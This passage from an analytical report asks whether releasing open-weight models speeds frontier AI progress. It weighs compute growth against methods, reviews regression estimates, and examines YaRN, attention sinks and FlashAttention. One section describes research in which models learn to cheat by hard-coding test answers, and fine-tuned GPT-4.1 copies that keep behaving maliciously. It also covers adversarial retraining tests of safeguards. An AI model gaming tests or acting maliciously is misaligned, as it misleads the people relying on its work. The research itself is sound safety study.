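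A withheld method from 2025 or 2026 that nobody had reproduced would be strong evidence against the premise. There is no well-documented example, and the overall gap between open and closed models does not suggest one. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI that put open-weight models 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Epoch's average gap since January 2026 is four months. The two figures use different measures, but a secret method that gave one company a lasting advantage should have widened the gap.

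However, an average can hide an advantage in one area. A closed model may be ahead because its developer has more compute, better data or a secret method, and we can't tell which from its scores alone. If a laboratory has kept an important technique secret since 2025, other developers may have matched its results by spending more, without learning the technique.

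## How much of frontier progress comes from compute, and how much from better methods?

A developer can sometimes make up for a shortage of chips with a better method, or for not knowing a rival's method with a larger training run. How much each contributes to progress matters here because releasing a model can reveal a method or help other people find one, but it doesn't give them more chips. EleutherAI argues from the premise that developers make stronger models mainly by adding compute, data and engineering talent. If compute alone accounted for nearly all frontier progress, even a release that led to many new methods would do little to improve the strongest models.

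### Adding up compute and methods

Write C for training compute and A for the efficiency of the methods, measured against those of some starting year. Effective compute is then

E = A × C.

If developers can reach a given capability with a third of the compute they needed a year ago, A has tripled. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

ln E = ln A + ln C,

so the yearly growth rates of compute and methods add in logarithms. Suppose compute grows fivefold in a year and the efficiency of methods threefold. Effective compute grows fifteenfold. Since ln 5 is about 1.61 and ln 3 about 1.10, compute contributes 1.61 out of 2.71, or 59%, and methods contribute the other 41%.

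In this formula, "methods" (A) includes anything that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, including better training data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho argues that better data may account for most of the gain in A, so he prefers the term "software progress". Developers who release models openly usually keep their training data private, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, so other developers receive only part of what made the training efficient.

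Compute can grow because developers buy more chips or because each dollar buys more computing. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that a developer on a fixed budget still benefits from better chips and widely known methods, while a leading developer also benefits from its growing budget. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*.

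### A comparison of 809 models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the effects of compute and methods using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They collected each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and estimated the model's training compute by the usual rule of six operations per weight for each training token.

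They adjusted each score y for guessing and converted it into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)). A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1 and 88% becomes about 2. This stretches out the top of the scale, where a model can improve a lot and gain only a few percentage points. They then fitted the equation

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. The period effect is the gain shared by models released around the same time, after allowing for compute, and Mertens and colleagues treat it as progress in shared methods. The developer effect is the advantage common to one company's models, which they call its "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to each model.

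Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, the shared gain was 0.69, and

10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5.

A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to reach the score that a similar developer reached in late 2024. This is a gain of roughly 3.5 times a year, but it was not steady, since the estimate for the middle period, 0.70, was already as high as the estimate for the last.

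Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compared the best-scoring models from the first and last periods in their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounted for 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's. These are shares of each model's whole performance, not of the improvement between them, which is what matters for the speed of progress.

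GPT-4.5 gained an estimated 2.9 in log-odds from compute, 0.7 from shared methods and 0.3 from the difference between the two companies. It lost 1.3 because it did worse than expected for an OpenAI model of its time with its compute. The total improvement was about 2.5, so compute alone would have been more than enough to produce it.

The two main numbers are easy to reproduce. Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. The base-10 logarithm of 5,000 is 3.7, and multiplying that by 0.79 gives about 2.9. For the 7.5-fold gain in shared methods, the logarithm is 0.875, and the same multiplication gives about 0.7. Compute therefore supplied about 81% of their combined gain. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% on the test. It would have scored about 73% without the gain from shared methods, and about 23% without the extra compute.

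Methods mattered much more for small models. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15% used about 10^23.1 operations. By the end of the data, an NVIDIA model called Minitron 4B did so with about 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. Including small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. Efficiency also varied widely between companies. A typical small developer would have needed 60 times as much compute to match the results of Microsoft, which concentrated on small models. Even within one company, after allowing for release dates, some models used compute about 41 times as efficiently as others.

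Some of these reductions in compute are smaller than they look. NVIDIA made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller one on the larger one's outputs, and the figure of 10^21.4 excludes the compute NVIDIA used for the larger model. Distillation like this reduces the compute needed to make a capable model, but it doesn't by itself advance the frontier, because someone has to train the stronger model first.

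### Did compute really grow 5,000-fold?

The share for compute at the frontier depends heavily on how much compute two models used. Llama 2 70B is straightforward. It has 70 billion weights and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues used about 4 × 10²⁷, based on an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain.

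The LifeArchitect figure for GPT-4.5's training compute is probably much too high. Epoch AI's estimate is about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, only 76 times as much as Llama 2 70B. Its estimate for xAI's Grok-3, released in the same month, is 4.6 × 10²⁶, which makes Grok-3 the first model in its data to exceed 10²⁶. If the LifeArchitect figure were right, OpenAI would have used nearly nine times as much compute for GPT-4.5 as xAI did for Grok-3.

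OpenAI's own description also suggests a smaller number. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes the company's chief system architect as saying the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" after GPT-4. If he meant ten times the training compute, the target was about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, or 250 times as much as Llama 2 70B.

If compute increased 500-fold, which would put GPT-4.5 at about the level of Grok-3, it adds 2.7 × 0.79, or about 2.1, to the log-odds. Compute's share of the gain from compute and shared methods then falls from 81% to about 76%. With Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, the share falls to 68%. That estimate is also uncertain, since Epoch AI appears to have inferred it from GPT-4.5's test scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of about 2.2 on average.

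The choice of Llama 2 70B as the starting point matters even more, because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier and, by Epoch AI's estimate, had trained it with 25 times as much compute. Much of the increase that Mertens and colleagues measured is therefore the gap between Llama 2 70B and the frontier in 2023. If compute rose tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and shared methods improved 7.5-fold, compute contributed only about 53% of the gain.

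The value of 0.79 may also be too high for the largest models. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times as much compute added 0.47 to the log-odds, while the shared gain over time was 0.80. That gain is equivalent to using about 50 times as much compute, compared with 7.5 times in the full data. A sample of 61 models is too small to be conclusive, but these models are closer to the frontier than most of the 809 in the full data. The table shows how each assumption changes the share.

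| Models compared | Increase in compute | Compute's share, all 809 models | Compute's share, 61 larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, as Mertens and colleagues estimate | 5,000-fold | 81% | 68% |
| The same, if GPT-4.5 used about as much as Grok-3 | 500-fold | 76% | 61% |
| The same, with Epoch AI's estimate | 76-fold | 68% | 52% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, if OpenAI used ten times as much | 10-fold | 53% | 37% |

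These shares exclude the developer effects and the remainders. They also hold the rest of the regression fixed, although correcting the compute figures for many models would change it somewhat.

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates, and compute was still the largest contributor. The best model in the last period was then DeepSeek V3, from which DeepSeek made R1. They put V3's training at 10^25.8 operations, which matches a count of all 671 billion of its weights, but the model uses only 37 billion on any one token. By the rule applied earlier to Kimi K2, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, only four times as many as Llama 2 70B's. Compute's share would then be about 40%, so the repeated analysis doesn't support the figure of 80% to 90%.

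The finding that more compute reliably improves scores is much better supported, since it is based on hundreds of models. However, those models are not all independent, because most of the data came from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, where 770 entries were built on only 211 base models.

### Which methods produced the gains

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which methods account for the gains in pre-training efficiency, which Ho and colleagues had estimated at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each one saved.

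Most improvements saved little compute. Changes to how a model encodes word order, keeps its internal numbers in a stable range or adjusts its weights during training each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so a model with all the improvements, including a major design change described below, was only 7.9 times as efficient as the oldest design, while multiplying the separate savings gave 21.7.

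Two changes helped much more at large scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and almost all language models now use in some form. The other was a new way to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws favoured larger models, but DeepMind's 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla showed that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion.

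Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the compute levels of 2023, the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7, and the other changes about 2.6. These multiply to a gain of about 3,360, and the first two account for 88% of it on a log scale. The remaining factor of 6.5 between their total and the earlier estimate could come from better data, smaller improvements they didn't test, or errors in their projection.

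DeepMind never released Chinchilla's weights, but other developers could adopt both changes from the papers. Publication was therefore enough to spread the largest gains in this period. However, Gundlach and colleagues covered only progress up to 2023 and did not test post-training, where a released model is more useful to outside researchers.

Their experiments also complicate the split between compute and methods. In their tests, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from about 8 times at one level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. So A partly depends on C. If A grows in proportion to C raised to some power s, then

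ln E = constant + (1 + s) × ln C.

More compute now raises effective compute both directly and by making the method more valuable. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, compute grows 4.1-fold each year and developers keep using the same kind of Transformer. Their methods seem to improve by 63% a year (an s of about 0.35) when measured against an LSTM, but don't improve at all when measured against an earlier Transformer of ordinary design. A study that used the LSTM as its baseline would therefore report steady progress in methods even though nobody had discovered anything new.

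Dividing credit for that extra gain between compute and the Transformer is arbitrary, because the gain required both. The added compute would have achieved much less without the Transformer, which would have been only a modest improvement at the earlier scale. A published method can therefore help a leading developer more than a small one, because the leader uses it at a larger scale. This is a reason to doubt that public knowledge mainly helps developers who are behind.

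These results rest on very small models. The Transformers in the scaling experiments had at most 29 million weights, and Ho points out that the projection to large models spans about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25% either way and found that the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain, but they did not directly measure a factor of 352.

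### Current estimates of the two growth rates

Most recent estimates put efficiency gains from better methods at about 3 to 6 times a year, but they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model that reaches a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The factor was about 3 after researchers limited the comparison to open models, to remove the effect of changing competition between sellers, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. This figure measures progress in running models, which may differ from progress in training them.

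*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one scale of capability and estimated how fast the compute needed to reach a given point on it was falling. Its main estimate was a factor of about 6 per year, with intervals running from 2 to 50 across model families. Other analyses of the same data gave factors of 10 or 20. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed a factor of about 4 per year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

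Ho's own best guess is higher, about 10 times a year, because he includes post-training. He gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. In one of his examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on a general knowledge test. Comparing such models suggests a lower figure, 2 to 5 times a year.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It tracks the least compute any developer has needed to reach a level of capability that already exists. Later developers can reach that level by distilling a stronger model, which the first developer to reach it could not do. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast methods improve at the frontier.

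| Source | Yearly gain from methods | Range | Compute's share if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, for 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 times | Not given | 68% |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | Not given | 59% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2 to 50 | 47% |
| Epoch AI newsletter, including post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 41% |

The ranges matter more than the central figures because compute contributes 70% of progress if methods improve twofold a year, but 29% if they improve fiftyfold. Developers also rarely publish their training compute, which limits all the studies. Ho's earlier work assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could greatly lower the estimated growth rate.

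Estimates of compute growth agree more closely, at least up to 2024. Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier models grew by 4 to 5 times a year between 2010 and May 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little good data on individual models since then. Spending on compute is still growing by about 4 times a year at Anthropic and about 3 times at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But those budgets also pay for experiments and for serving customers, so they don't show how much compute goes into training any one model.

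### Reasoning models after March 2025

The data used by Mertens and colleagues ends in March 2025, so it provides little evidence about reasoning models, which have driven much of the progress since. They also left out the ten reasoning models that were available by then, including o1. These models use more compute when they answer, and the researchers had no figures for that extra compute. When they added the ten models back in, training compute accounted for less of the frontier progress but was still the largest factor.

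Ho and Arden Berg estimated that the first reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as ordinary models would from ten times the pre-training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that made them as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. The comparison slightly overstates the gain, because reasoning models give longer answers, which customers pay for each time they use the model.

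GPT-5, released in August 2025, advanced the frontier without a larger training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI got a better model from less total training compute by putting more post-training into a smaller model. In the formula, A rose by more than C fell. A regression whose data end with GPT-4.5 does not capture this change.

Compute still matters. Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception because post-training would soon grow enough to raise total training compute again. Still, reasoning training shows that a new method can advance the frontier substantially within a few months. It is also part of post-training, the stage where outside researchers can do the most with released weights.

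### What faster growth would do to arrival dates

A worked example shows how much a change in either growth rate would matter. Suppose again that compute grows fivefold a year and methods threefold. Consider a level of capability that is due in 36 months. Reaching it requires effective compute to grow by

3 × (ln 5 + ln 3) ≈ 8.12

in logarithms. Now suppose that release makes methods improve 10% faster in logarithmic terms, so that they grow by about 3.35 times a year. The time needed becomes

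8.12 / (1.61 + 1.1 × 1.10) ≈ 2.88 years,

or about 34.6 months. The level arrives 1.4 months sooner. If compute grew 10% faster instead, by about 5.9 times a year, the level would arrive after 34 months, or 2 months sooner.

The 10% is illustrative, since nobody has measured how much open release adds to either growth rate. If open release made methods improve only 1% faster, it would save about four days over three years. The results also depend on the starting rates. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, making them improve 10% faster would save about two months over the same period.

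A slowdown in compute would also make methods more important. If compute grew only twofold a year and methods still improved threefold, reaching the same level would take about 54 months. If methods improved 10% faster, it would take about 3 months less. Mertens and colleagues consider such a slowdown possible, and Cunningham and colleagues point to limits on electricity and capital.

### Why a large share for compute does not settle the question

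Even if compute accounted for 80% of frontier progress, release could still have sped up that progress by increasing the growth of compute. None of these studies examines what caused compute to grow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which more capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for the compute to make the next models more capable. If a published method made a company's products more useful and the company spent the extra revenue on chips, the resulting progress would show up in a regression as an effect of compute. Releases might also affect spending more directly, for example by worrying investors or attracting them.

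The gain that Mertens and colleagues assign to shared methods has a similar problem, because their regression measures only the average improvement over time, not how methods spread. A method can become common because someone published it, engineers changed jobs, developers studied a released model, or several companies discovered it independently. Open release could account for much of the 7.5-fold gain or almost none of it. A company's "secret sauce" may also consist partly of published methods that its engineers are better at choosing and combining.

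Developers also need compute to find out which methods work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A company with that much compute can test many ideas, so it might soon have found a method that outsiders publish even without their work. It can also test outsiders' ideas at a larger scale than they can, and a method like the Transformer helps most at large scale. How much outside research speeds up such a company depends on how often it supplies an idea the company would not soon have found itself.

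## What has research on released models found, and has any of it made frontier models stronger?

At least one method that researchers developed on released weights has gone into a frontier company's model. The method, YaRN, lets a model handle longer texts. OpenAI used it in gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI keeps the design of its flagship models secret, so outsiders don't know whether those use YaRN too. Most of the other outside findings that are known to have reached a frontier company spread through papers and code, and would have spread that way even if nobody had released any weights.

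Research on behaviour depends on weights much more heavily.

### What researchers need weights for

When a language model processes a token, it draws on the tokens before it, a step known as attention. The model gives each available token a score xᵢ and converts the scores into weights (a different use of the word from a model's trained weights):

wᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σ e^(xⱼ).

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) looked inside four families of released models to find out why they failed on long texts when a common memory-saving method discarded what they had stored about the oldest tokens. When Llama 2 13B kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity rose to 5,158. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a value of 5 is roughly like choosing between five equally likely tokens. When the model kept the first four tokens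 as well as the latest 1,020, its perplexity was only 5.4.

The first four tokens mattered because of their position. Perplexity was still only 5.6 after the researchers replaced them with line breaks. When they averaged attention scores in Llama 2 7B over 256 sentences, they found that above the two lowest layers, the model attended heavily to the first token, whatever it was. Their explanation is that attention weights have to add up to 1, so a model with nothing useful to attend to must still put the weight somewhere, and every later token can attend to the first one. They called such tokens attention sinks.

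API customers could have noticed a model getting worse on long texts, but they could not have found the cause because they had no way to read its attention scores or delete selected tokens from its memory.

Research on sinks continues on newer models. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) compares how they develop in four families. Gemma forms sinks early and strengthens them in later layers, while Llama's are already at full strength in the first layer the researchers measured. Qwen3.6 goes in and out of sink-like states. The researchers needed a different measure for gpt-oss because some of its layers can attend only to nearby tokens and lose access to the first one. To test what causes sinks, they also intervened in the models' internal states, which no ordinary API allows.

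Studying how a model changes during training requires checkpoints, which were available for only three of the six models in the comparison described earlier. Some questions also require the training data. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, Stella Biderman gives the example of checking whether a model has invented something or is repeating its training data. Anyone can check this for EleutherAI's models, but not for Kimi K3.

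Retraining a model shows whether its safeguards survive an attempt to remove them. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training text. Before release, it trained copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. The copies did not reach OpenAI's threshold for high capability. OpenAI didn't need to release the model to run this test, but the release lets outsiders repeat it with other data and methods.

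### What a fine-tuning service allows

Researchers can run some retraining experiments without a model's weights, because companies let customers train certain closed models through an interface. Two studies of a technique called inoculation prompting show what researchers can do with access to the weights and with access only to the interface.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained small open-weight models on flawed examples. In one experiment, the examples were programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to the single test shown in the prompt. A model trained on such programs normally learns to cheat. The researchers added an instruction to every training prompt that asked for this behaviour, for instance code that passes the given test and fails on everything else. When they later tested the model without the instruction, it cheated less than a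 model trained on the same programs with ordinary prompts. Their explanation is that a model asked to cheat during training learns less about cheating when it isn't asked to.

They ran this experiment on a version of Qwen 2 7B that had only been pre-trained, and averaged the results over five training runs. They also tried the technique on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B with other kinds of flawed data. With Gemma, changing "behave" to "respond" in the instruction made the technique much less effective.

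*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested a version of the technique on GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model. The researchers trained eight copies on insecure code, with an instruction describing the model as a malicious assistant. After training, the copies still misbehaved under some other instructions, including a harmless one. The researchers therefore needed only a fine-tuning interface to find a serious weakness in a safety technique, on a model much closer to the frontier than Qwen 2 7B.

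However, customers can train only the models a company offers, with the settings it allows. The researchers could not have started from GPT-4.1 as it was before post-training, or looked inside the trained copies to see where the bad behaviour came from. A company can also withdraw access. Biderman describes academics who worked with Google on Baldur, a model for formal reasoning, and lost access to it when the project ended.

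The evidence supports the part of EleutherAI's argument about research on model behaviour well. Researchers can do some of this work through APIs and fine-tuning services, but to explain why a model behaves as it does, they usually need its weights, and sometimes its checkpoints and training data.

### From released weights to an OpenAI model

YaRN builds on rotary position embeddings, which many models use to keep track of word order. These embeddings rotate pairs of numbers inside the model by an angle that grows with each token's position, and some pairs rotate faster than others. Llama 2 was trained on texts of up to about 4,000 tokens, so its slow pairs never rotated as far in training as they do in longer texts, and the model breaks down on those texts.

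Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, solved this by slowing down some pairs and leaving others alone. To handle texts s times as long, they replaced each pair's rotation speed θ with

(1 − γ) × θ/s + γ × θ.

If a pair made less than one rotation over the original length, γ is 0. The pair then rotates s times more slowly, which keeps its angles in the range the model was trained on. If a pair made more than 32 rotations, γ is 1 and its speed stays the same, because fast pairs encode the order of neighbouring tokens. Between these limits, γ rises steadily from 0 to 1. YaRN also slightly adjusts the attention scores.

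The researchers then trained Llama 2 for 400 steps, each on 64 sequences of about 64,000 tokens, for a total of about 1.7 billion tokens. Meta had used 2 trillion to train the original model. Another 200 steps produced models that worked at 128,000 tokens. Without released weights, the team would have had to pre-train a model first, using more than a thousand times as much text.

Earlier versions of the idea came from hobbyists and spread quickly. One first appeared in a Reddit post, and Alibaba used it in Qwen 7B. Peng and colleagues write that Meta's Code Llama used another under a different name. By August 2025, OpenAI was using YaRN to extend gpt-oss's context window to 131,072 tokens.

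The evidence for attention sinks is weaker. In gpt-oss, OpenAI added a learned number b to the attention formula for each attention head, one of the parallel units that compute attention in a layer:

wᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^b + Σ e^(xⱼ)).

The weights no longer have to add up to 1. Suppose a token can attend to two tokens, both with a score of 0. The ordinary formula gives each a weight of 50%. If b is 3, each gets about 4.5%, so the model can largely ignore both. OpenAI calls this "similar to" attention sinks and to an earlier proposal that amounts to setting b to 0. It cites both but does not explain how its engineers came up with the design.

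Xiao and colleagues had already tested a related change by training three models of 160 million weights from scratch. A model with a dedicated sink token needed to keep only that token, while an ordinary model needed to keep several of its first tokens. With four kept, the ordinary model's perplexity was 18.05, compared with 18.02 for the model with the dedicated sink, so the gain was mostly in convenience. Two members of the team also worked at Meta, which could have studied Llama 2 without releasing it, but the other models the team examined came from other developers.

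YaRN's direct effect on the frontier was probably small too. Peng and colleagues report that it needed about a tenth as many tokens as earlier methods. It used less than 0.1% as much text as the original training, so an earlier method would have used around 1%. At the growth rates assumed in the previous section, saving 1% of training compute speeds up progress by little more than a day. This estimate leaves out any improvement in how well the model handles long texts, which could matter more. But OpenAI also had other published methods to choose from, and possibly its own.

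It is also unclear how closely gpt-oss resembles OpenAI's flagship models. OpenAI knew that anyone would be able to inspect gpt-oss, so it had a reason to build the model from published methods and keep its own methods secret. If it did, the flagships rely less on outside research than gpt-oss does. But OpenAI's engineers could easily have used YaRN in other models once they had used it in one.

### Findings that spread through papers and code

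Rotary embeddings come from a 2021 paper by researchers at a Chinese company. EleutherAI soon used them in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and then in GPT-NeoX-20B. Google used them in PaLM, its closed model of April 2022, according to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of model designs. OpenAI later used them in gpt-oss. Developers could adopt the embeddings from the paper alone, though good results in EleutherAI's models may have encouraged some to try them.

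PaLM also has parallel layers like those of GPT-NeoX-20B. *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024) credits this design to Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki, who built GPT-J. Black and colleagues note that GPT-J had no standard published reference, so its public code helped document the design. Google needed to know only the design to use it. Google could have thought of such a simple change independently, so the order of events does not prove that it copied GPT-J.

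*CodeFuse-13B* (2023), a paper on a code-writing model, reports a speedup of about 15% from parallel layers, the same figure EleutherAI reported. If Google gained as much on PaLM and would not otherwise have used parallel layers, the change was worth about 19 days of progress at the same growth rates.

FlashAttention, a method developed by academic researchers, probably had a larger effect. It computes exactly the same attention weights but moves less data to and from a chip's main memory. *FlashAttention* (2022) reports training the smallest GPT-2 in 2.7 days, compared with 4.7 days using NVIDIA's Megatron-LM code and 9.5 days using Hugging Face's version. OpenAI used the method for gpt-oss.

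Training with FlashAttention was about 1.7 times as fast as with Megatron-LM. A gain that large would be worth about ten weeks to frontier developers, but they probably gained less, because large models spend much of their training time on calculations that FlashAttention does not change. *FlashBoB* (2026), which speeds up a related attention calculation, reports the same limit in its tests on ten models, including Pythia, Llama and Qwen. Measuring speed also requires only a model's design, since a copy filled with random numbers would run just as fast.

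| Finding | Did it depend on released weights? | Documented use by a frontier company |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary embeddings (2021) | No | Google's PaLM, OpenAI's gpt-oss |
| Parallel layers (2021) | No, the design was enough | Google's PaLM |
| FlashAttention (2022) | No | OpenAI's gpt-oss |
| Attention sinks (2023) | Yes | A similar mechanism in OpenAI's gpt-oss |
| YaRN (2023) | Yes | OpenAI's gpt-oss |

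Released weights should matter most for reinforcement learning, because researchers need a capable model before they can train it to reason. Adoption by leading companies is also hardest to see in this area. OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss to reason with techniques "similar" to those it used for o3, one of its closed models, but it does not name the algorithm or list the outside work it drew on. Leading companies could cheaply test the methods DeepSeek published, and very likely at least one has. This is an inference from their incentives, and it does not show that they kept the methods they tested.

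### How much compute 36 innovations required

Outsiders can contribute only innovations they have the compute to develop. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how much compute it took to develop pre-training innovations. He listed 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models whose developers had described their training in detail. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper. He also recorded the total speed of the chips used.

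The amounts varied widely. The Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, FlashAttention used about 6 × 10²⁰, and multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens at once, used nearly 4 × 10²³. Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations, because they were mostly ways of running the same calculations more efficiently. Some of these still needed thousands of chips for a short test.

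Barnett then asked how many innovations a group with limited resources could have made. About half of the innovations used no more operations than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more computing speed than eight NVIDIA H100 chips provide.

A small outside group usually faces both limits at once. By the figures in Barnett's table, only 11 to 13 of the 36 fall within both. Of the 14 that date from 2023 or later, only one does, a method for reducing the time chips sit idle when a model is split across several of them.

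The compute required has also grown, by a factor of about 2.5 a year if innovations that used negligible compute are left out. If that continues, the median will reach about 10²⁴ operations by 2028, slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 2 70B. Some later innovations may have been possible with less compute, since researchers who had less would probably have run smaller experiments. But Barnett counted only the compute behind published results, which leaves out failed experiments.

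These numbers suggest that small groups will make fewer of the important discoveries in pre-training, whether or not companies release weights. Many of the 36 did not depend on released language models. For example, byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens, dates from 2015, before there were any released language models to study.

The prospects are better in post-training, which Barnett left out. Not counting the extra computation for long sequences, YaRN's 400 training steps on the smaller Llama 2 model took roughly 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-2 required. Released weights therefore probably increase the number of people who can work on post-training far more than the number who can improve pre-training.

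### Do open models set the pace of AI research?

EleutherAI expected its release to do little for capabilities. *Towards fully open models for US research & industry*, a manifesto from the ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, takes the opposite view. It calls open weights and data "the core currency of recent AI research", because researchers use them to develop new designs and training methods. It argues that closed companies can explore only some of the possible ideas and spend most of their resources on the next model, while the open community works on ideas that could transform the field in two, five or ten years.

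There is good evidence that researchers rely on open models. The ATOM Project's manifesto reports that by August 2025, models derived from Alibaba's Qwen made up more than 40% of the new language models added each month to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Research on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers had also mostly used Qwen. But these facts are evidence of what outsiders use, and offer little evidence of what the leading companies adopt. The manifesto's main historical example is the Transformer, which Google invented and shared in a paper. The manifesto's signatories also include the heads of organisations that build or host open models and would benefit from the funding it calls for.

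EleutherAI's position is not entirely consistent. In her Senate statement, Biderman, its executive director, called open source researchers the "core innovation engine" of AI. If they are, helping them probably speeds up frontier progress. The two claims can be reconciled if the researchers' innovations spread through publications. Her examples include the Transformer, FlashAttention and rotary embeddings, all of which other developers could use without anyone's model weights.

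She also said that people at universities and non-profit organisations did much of this work. Barnett classes only 7 of his 36 innovations as academic and the rest as coming from industry. A simple count can mislead, however, because one of the seven is FlashAttention, which was probably worth more than most of the others. Barnett also gives little credit to informal work. He credits a 2023 industry paper with the idea of changing the base frequency of rotary embeddings to handle longer texts, but according to Peng and colleagues, a pseudonymous developer had already posted a method that works by changing the same number.

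EleutherAI expected companies to use its ideas. It held its research discussions in public, and Phang and colleagues worried that industry laboratories with more resources could take its ideas and carry them out faster. They accepted this risk as part of working in the open. They worried mostly about credit, but a company that carries out an outsider's idea faster may also make a better model sooner.

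Sceptics reply that results from small models often fail to hold at larger scale, so leading companies can ignore most of them. Some evidence supports this. Barnett points out that only some of the papers in his list include tests at large scale, and that such tests may take much more compute than the original work. For example, a method for teaching models to fill gaps in the middle of a text had already been published with extensive experiments when DeepSeek checked it. DeepSeek's check used about 8.6 × 10²² operations, more than the original experiments and more than EleutherAI used to train GPT-NeoX-20B.

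Results can also depend on the model family. *Before Attention Sinks Form* found differences between Gemma, Llama, gpt-oss and Qwen, so a finding based on only one of them may not hold for the others. If most reinforcement learning research uses Qwen, some of the results may apply only to Qwen.

But many kinds of improvement are much safer to scale up. In Barnett's table, 13 of the 36 innovations, including FlashAttention, are more efficient ways of doing mathematically equivalent calculations. These methods may save less time on a large model, but they don't make its answers worse. YaRN isn't guaranteed to preserve the quality of answers, but it still carried over from Llama models of 7 and 13 billion weights to a model of 117 billion with a different design.

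A leading company can also test a hundred outside ideas and keep the two that work. So if most outside results fail at scale, outsiders would contribute less to the frontier, but still something. Measuring that contribution would require knowing which outside ideas a leading company had tested, which ones it kept and how much they improved its models. Only the companies have that information.

### Findings that improve both safety and capability

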